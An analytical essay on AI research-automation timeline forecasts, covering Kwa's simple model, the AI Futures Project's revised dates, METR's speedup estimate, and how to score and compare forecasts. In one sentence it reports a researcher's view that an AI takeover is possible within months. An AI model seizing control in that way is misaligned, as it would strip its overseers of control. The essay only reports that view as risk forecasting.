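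The original version based its AC date on time horizons, so the problem of shrinking doublings affected it too. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, a February 2026 note by Thomas Kwa, points out that the parameter for whether each doubling is easier than the last could by itself move AC from 2028 to 2049. Kwa thought nobody could determine this parameter precisely, because time horizon is too poorly defined. Switching to uplift in August reduced the difficulty, since uplift should grow more nearly exponentially. Forecasts for the later stages are also sensitive to the parameter that sets how quickly research taste improves as effective compute grows.

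### A model with eight parameters

Kwa's alternative has eight parameters, while the AI Futures Model had 33. It leaves out research taste and time horizons, and its two main equations fit on two lines:

research output = (human labor / (1 − f))^α × compute^ζ

log(f / (1 − f)) = v × log(effective compute / E)

Here f is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and E is the effective compute at which f is one half. People work only on the tasks AI can't do, so automating half the tasks doubles the effect of their labor and automating 99% multiplies it by 100. Research output improves algorithms, with diminishing returns, and better algorithms raise effective compute.

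The inputs are mostly educated guesses. Kwa assumed that AI could do between 25% and 50% of research tasks in January 2026, and that each year algorithms were becoming five times as efficient and compute was growing 2.6-fold. With a middle value for v, effective compute must grow about 17-fold to take AI from 50% of tasks to 73%.

These figures allow a rough check on the result. For f to rise from 37.5% to 99%, log(f / (1 − f)) has to rise by 5.1, using natural logarithms. This requires the logarithm of effective compute to rise by about 14.5. It grows by log(5 × 2.6), or about 2.6, each year, so f reaches 99% after about 5.7 years, in late 2031. METR's full simulation gives a later median, in 2032, partly because METR assumes slower growth in compute after 2029.

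Kwa made several deliberately conservative assumptions. In the model, AI never automates every task, and more work on automated tasks can't make up for a shortage of people on the rest. Labor also has little effect on research output. With middling values for the exponents, 100 times as much labor raises output only about 2.6 times, while Redwood Research's exponent of 0.55 would raise it 13 times. Labor's exponent hardly affects the forecast date, though, because compute and labor both grow quickly in the model. The date depends most on how sharply returns to research diminish and how quickly automation increases as AI improves.

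After experimenting with such models, Kwa concluded that any reasonable one would predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalled or people deliberately slowed it. That conclusion is more useful than the median because it holds under fairly large changes to the assumptions. But Kwa could not test the model on earlier years, since AI did too little research before 2025 for the main effect to show up.

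### How the dates have moved

AI 2027's authors have revised their dates repeatedly, first later and then earlier. The table gives the medians of two of them.

| When | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Main stated reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | 2028 | 2030 | None, since AI 2027 had just come out |
| Winter 2025–26 | AC | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | A new model in which AI speeds up research less before it fully automates coding |
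| April 2026 | AC | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | Faster growth in time horizons and better coding agents |
| August 2026 | AC | November 2027 | January 2030 | New methods based on uplift and revenue |
| November 2026 | SAR | 2027 | 2027 | METR's assessment of Anthropic |

Readers have often misread these changes. The AI Futures Project's team has no single forecast, and when a reader commented on its blog that the winter update had moved AC from 2027 to 2031, an author, apparently Kokotajlo, replied that his own shift was "more like from 2027 to 2029".

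In April the AI Futures Project gave enough detail to trace the causes of a change in Kokotajlo's forecast. He had cut his estimate of the doubling time for time horizons from 5.5 months to 4. Impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, he had also lowered the time horizon he thought AC required from three years to one. The lower requirement removes 1.6 doublings, which would take about six months at the new rate. His median moved about a year and a half earlier, so most of the change came from faster growth and newer data. Both authors also gave a little weight to researchers at AI companies who kept predicting automated research even sooner, in private as well as in public.

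The authors described the August change as slight, though Kokotajlo's median moved by more than half a year. Part of the shift may come from a change in what they were forecasting. Previously, some of them had allowed for governments slowing AI down and others hadn't. They now agreed to forecast what would happen if development went as fast as was technically feasible, and removing the chance of a slowdown can only make a forecast date earlier.

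A median also doesn't show how unsure they were. In August Kokotajlo gave AC a 10% chance of arriving by January 2027 and a 90% chance by April 2030. Lifland gave it a 90% chance by October 2070. The third author, Brendan Halstead, had a median of January 2029. His version of the model gave a 70% chance of AC by January 2030, which he cut to 60% because he distrusted the model's confidence.

### The November update

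On November 10, Lifland and colleagues announced that they all expected SAR in 2027 if nobody substantially slowed development, with medians ranging from May to November. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance of TED-AI before 2028. In August, even Kokotajlo, whose dates were the earliest, had given SAR a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

His forecast for automated research as a whole had moved earlier by more than a year, though a reader comparing his headline dates could easily miss this. His August median for AC was November 2027, and three months later the team's medians for SAR, a harder milestone, were in that month or earlier.

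The cause was METR's assessment of Anthropic, from which the forecasters inferred the 1.7-fold speedup. 新智元 reports that they compared this with AI 2027 by reproducing the scenario's rough trend in their model, where the speedup reached 1.7 only around April 2027. They then forecast SAR in several ways.

| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| The AI Futures Model, keeping only runs that match a speedup of 1.7 | February 2027 |
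| Extending the growth of research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the uplift that each extra ECI point brings | July or December 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's toy model | Some time in 2027 |
| Extending the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |

Most of these methods assume that automation won't speed up progress any further, so their dates could be too late. Dates based on the staff figures could instead be too early, since people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. Davidson's result holds only if better software can sustain an intelligence explosion without more chips. In that case, his model reaches superintelligence in about a year, and SAR sometime before that.

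### Filtering the model

The earliest date, a median of February 2027, comes from a method the authors call filtering. They ran the existing model many times with different parameter values, kept only the runs in which AI's contribution in November 2026 matched METR's figure, and looked at when SAR arrived in those runs. Filtering lets them use new evidence without rebuilding the model, and it accounts for automation speeding up research after November.

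When they also required a speedup of 1.2 in May 2026, the dates moved later, because most of the runs that reached 1.7 had climbed more steeply than from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months, and a steeper climb in 2026 leads to an earlier SAR in 2027. The required growth would still be fast, since AI's extra contribution would have risen from 0.2 to 0.7, doubling about every three months.

Filtering the runs on a speedup of 1.7 treats that figure as exact, although METR's estimate is very uncertain. Suppose the true figure is either 1.3 or 1.7, and the model gives these probabilities of 96% and 4%. If METR's evidence is three times as likely when the true figure is 1.7 as when it is 1.3, the probability of 1.7 rises only to 11%. The authors were right not to trust their 4% that much, because such a surprising estimate suggested a fault in the model. But a fault in the model also makes its forecasts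 less reliable, and fewer than one in 25 of its runs had reached a speedup of 1.7 even with Kokotajlo's aggressive settings.

### Why the model was wrong

Lifland and colleagues looked for the error in both the model's parameter values and its structure. They called this analysis highly preliminary and reached no strong conclusion. One of their leading candidates for the error concerns coding by AIs just short of AC.

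Some of the August inputs look too low if METR is right. With Kokotajlo's values, coding uplift would have grown from 2 in August to about 2.5 in early November. By Redwood Research's formula, an overall speedup of 1.7 needs an uplift of about 3.7 across all research labor, and the uplift for coding alone should be higher. Halstead had also warned in August that the model's data on compute and staffing dated from the previous December and took little account of rumored gains from pre-training, which he thought might push progress in 2026 above the trend.

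If the explanation is that the inputs were out of date, AI is further along than the authors thought, and SAR should come correspondingly sooner. If instead AIs well short of full automation can speed up research more than the model allows, a speedup of 1.7 is weaker evidence that SAR is close.

Filtering relies on the first explanation. In the median filtered run, AI already had the research taste of a typical researcher by September 2026. This has some support, since Halstead cited preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans' taste on tasks with checkable answers. But in October, Anthropic still needed people for the most important parts of model training, and OpenAI's agents were failing most of the longer tasks they attempted alone. The second explanation fits this evidence better, so February 2027 is probably too early, and the authors' own medians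 are also later.

### Comparing forecasters

Most apparent disagreements between forecasters change in size once they answer the same question. One direct comparison is available for SAR. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) put the chance of SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and would be surprised, but not shocked, if there were no slowdown and nothing close to SAR existed by the end of 2028. That 2027 estimate may be as little as ten or twenty percentage points below the AI Futures Project's "likely".

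Kwa's forecast of 2032 was made nine months earlier, using deliberately conservative assumptions, and was for 99% automation of research. That is close to SAR, though people would still be doing the last 1%. Because of these differences, its much later date isn't directly comparable. A fair comparison would use the AI Futures Project's forecasts from the same month as Kwa's, when Lifland expected AC alone in early 2032 and so was no more optimistic than Kwa.

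Other forecasts in the news concern different events. According to Mowshowitz, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, while the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks an AI takeover is possible within 6 to 12 months. Someone could hold both views, since Patel's forecast is about capability and Christiano's is about risk.

The forecasting company FutureSearch (2025) recalls that it helped write the AI 2027 timelines forecast but expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long as the project's other forecasters did. *Superhuman coding in AI 2027 not so fast* gives cost as one reason, since a superhuman coder has to be cheap enough to run in large numbers. The AI Futures team relied on an estimate that the price of AI output was falling about 50-fold a year, while FutureSearch expected closer to tenfold. A 1,000-fold drop in price takes 21 months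 at the first rate and 36 at the second.

FutureSearch also added ten months for difficulties that tests leave out, particularly setting priorities and communicating with teammates. This reason has held up fairly well, since agents still do badly on messy work. But it is a reason to expect the superhuman coder to arrive late, and the definition of AC drops the requirements for speed and numbers that made cost so important. FutureSearch's forecast therefore can't be used directly as a date for AC, and it could be right even if AC came early.

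Greenblatt has also revised his forecasts in both directions. In early 2025 he saw reasonable arguments for very fast progress that year, perhaps enough to reach an eight-hour time horizon by August. Greenblatt (2025) later explained in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that time horizons were instead doubling every 135 days, compared with 185 days in 2024, without any very large jump.

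By 2026 he expected faster progress than before. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, he says he had expected AI's time horizon on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check to be about four times as long as on METR's tasks, but it turned out to be about 20 times as long, with more than 100 times quite plausible. On randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies, he thought the horizon was only a half or a third as long as on METR's. A forecaster would therefore look far too pessimistic if judged only on the easily checked tasks, and might look too optimistic if judged only on company tasks.

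People can also consult forecasting platforms, but Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, complains that sites such as Metaculus cover only a small sample of general-interest questions and that their results can depend on technicalities in the wording. AI forecasters could fill some of the gaps. They now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, and can answer new ones without the weeks and thousands of dollars that a team of human experts needs. It is still unclear how well this skill carries over to extremely unusual questions, such as when SAR will arrive.

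### Scoring the forecasts

Nobody can grade a 2027 forecast in 2026, but forecasters can commit to answers on questions that resolve sooner. A good scoring rule is proper, meaning that people get their best expected score by stating what they believe. One such rule is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who believes an event is 30% likely expects a score of 0.21 by saying 30%, and 0.25 by saying either 10% or 50%.

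If AI was speeding up progress by at least 1.7 times in November 2026, a forecast of 4% scores 0.92 and a forecast of 20% scores 0.64. If it wasn't, the 4% forecast scores close to a perfect 0. Nobody knows which happened, because METR's estimate has such a wide range. A better question would have asked whether METR's published central estimate would reach a certain value by a certain date. Similar questions for 2027 could cover Anthropic's index scores, the success rate of OpenAI's agents on tasks of a fixed length, or the share of research that Claude leads. Each needs a named source and a fixed method, since both METR and the forecasters changed their measures during 2026.

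A grader can score a full distribution of dates as a series of yes-or-no questions, one for each date, but some dates are more informative than others. Kokotajlo's August forecast gave AC a 10% chance of arriving by January 2027, so its absence at that point would barely lower his score. He gave it a 50% chance by November 2027, while Lifland's published dates imply perhaps 15%. AC's absence by November would therefore be 1.7 times as likely under Lifland's forecast as under Kokotajlo's (85/50), and its arrival by then would be 3.3 times as likely under Kokotajlo's as under Lifland's (50/15).

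Measuring a forecaster's calibration takes many questions, because it means checking whether, for example, about a fifth of the events they gave a 20% chance happen. A forecaster who publishes dates for AC, SAR, TED-AI and superintelligence gets only four results. These are far from independent, because a single mistake about the pace of progress would shift all four dates and could make them all wrong.

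### Giving credit for changing your mind

A forecaster who never revised a date would be ignoring the evidence, though people often mock forecasters for revising. A fair method scores the forecast that was in force on each day and averages the results. Suppose a question stays open for a year and the answer turns out to be yes. Someone who says 10% for nine months and 70% for the last three gets an average Brier score of 0.63. Someone who makes the same change three months earlier gets a better score, 0.45, because the more accurate forecast was in force for longer.

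Mowshowitz criticized the reaction to METR's report. The companies had been describing their own faster pace for months, and he thought people should have made many of their updates then instead of waiting for outsiders to confirm the figures. The criticism has some merit, since Kokotajlo's team discounted Anthropic's staff surveys in August, and METR's estimate is closer to those surveys than to the team's own inputs. But the surveys had well-known faults, and a forecaster who believed every claim from an AI company would have done badly on Amodei's prediction about code.

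Revisions can also reveal bias. If forecasters use evidence well, nobody should be able to predict the direction of their next revision. In April, August and November, Kokotajlo moved his dates earlier, which is weak evidence that he was too slow to react each time. Three revisions would all go in the same direction a quarter of the time even if each were equally likely to go either way, and in 2025 he had moved his dates later.

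### Forecasts that assume no slowdown

The November forecasts apply only if nobody substantially slows AI development. This condition sensibly separates a technical question from a political one. As Nardo (2026) argues in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, forecasters who took trend lines seriously have a strong record on AI capabilities but a much worse one on politics, where no similar trends exist. The technical predictions in "What 2026 Looks Like" also mostly held up, while the political ones mostly didn't.

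The condition also lets the forecasters point to a slowdown and call the forecast void if SAR doesn't arrive in 2027. OpenAI's pause in September lasted less than two weeks, which hardly seems substantial, but a series of such pauses might be. Forecasters should therefore say in advance how long a delay would void the forecast and who would decide. A grader should still score every question that settled before the slowdown began.

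They could also publish a second forecast without the condition. In December 2026, a panel from the Swift Centre, a group of professional forecasters, estimated how long deliberate slowing by companies or governments would delay TED-AI. Oscar reports in *Expert forecasters estimate a 19% chance of deliberate pacing delaying TED-AI* that the panel gave a 19% chance of a delay of at least a year. Adding the panel's estimates to the AI Futures Project's distributions makes the median dates for TED-AI seven to nine months later.

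Four panelists gave a 25% to 30% chance that the American government would cause at least a month's delay, and four others gave 55% to 70%. Those who expected AI to arrive soonest tended to be in the lower group, presumably because a government would have less time to act. Oscar's calculation, however, uses the same probability of a slowdown for every timeline. Some panelists thought voluntary measures might already have guaranteed a month's delay.

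Voiding forecasts after a slowdown can also distort the record. Imagine 100 possible futures, in 60 of which SAR would arrive by the end of 2027 if nobody interfered. Governments alarmed by the pace of progress might slow AI in half of those 60 but only a tenth of the other 40. Voiding the forecasts in the slowed futures leaves 30 where SAR arrives by the deadline and 36 where it doesn't, so a forecaster who correctly said 60% would see SAR arrive in only 45% of the cases that could be graded.
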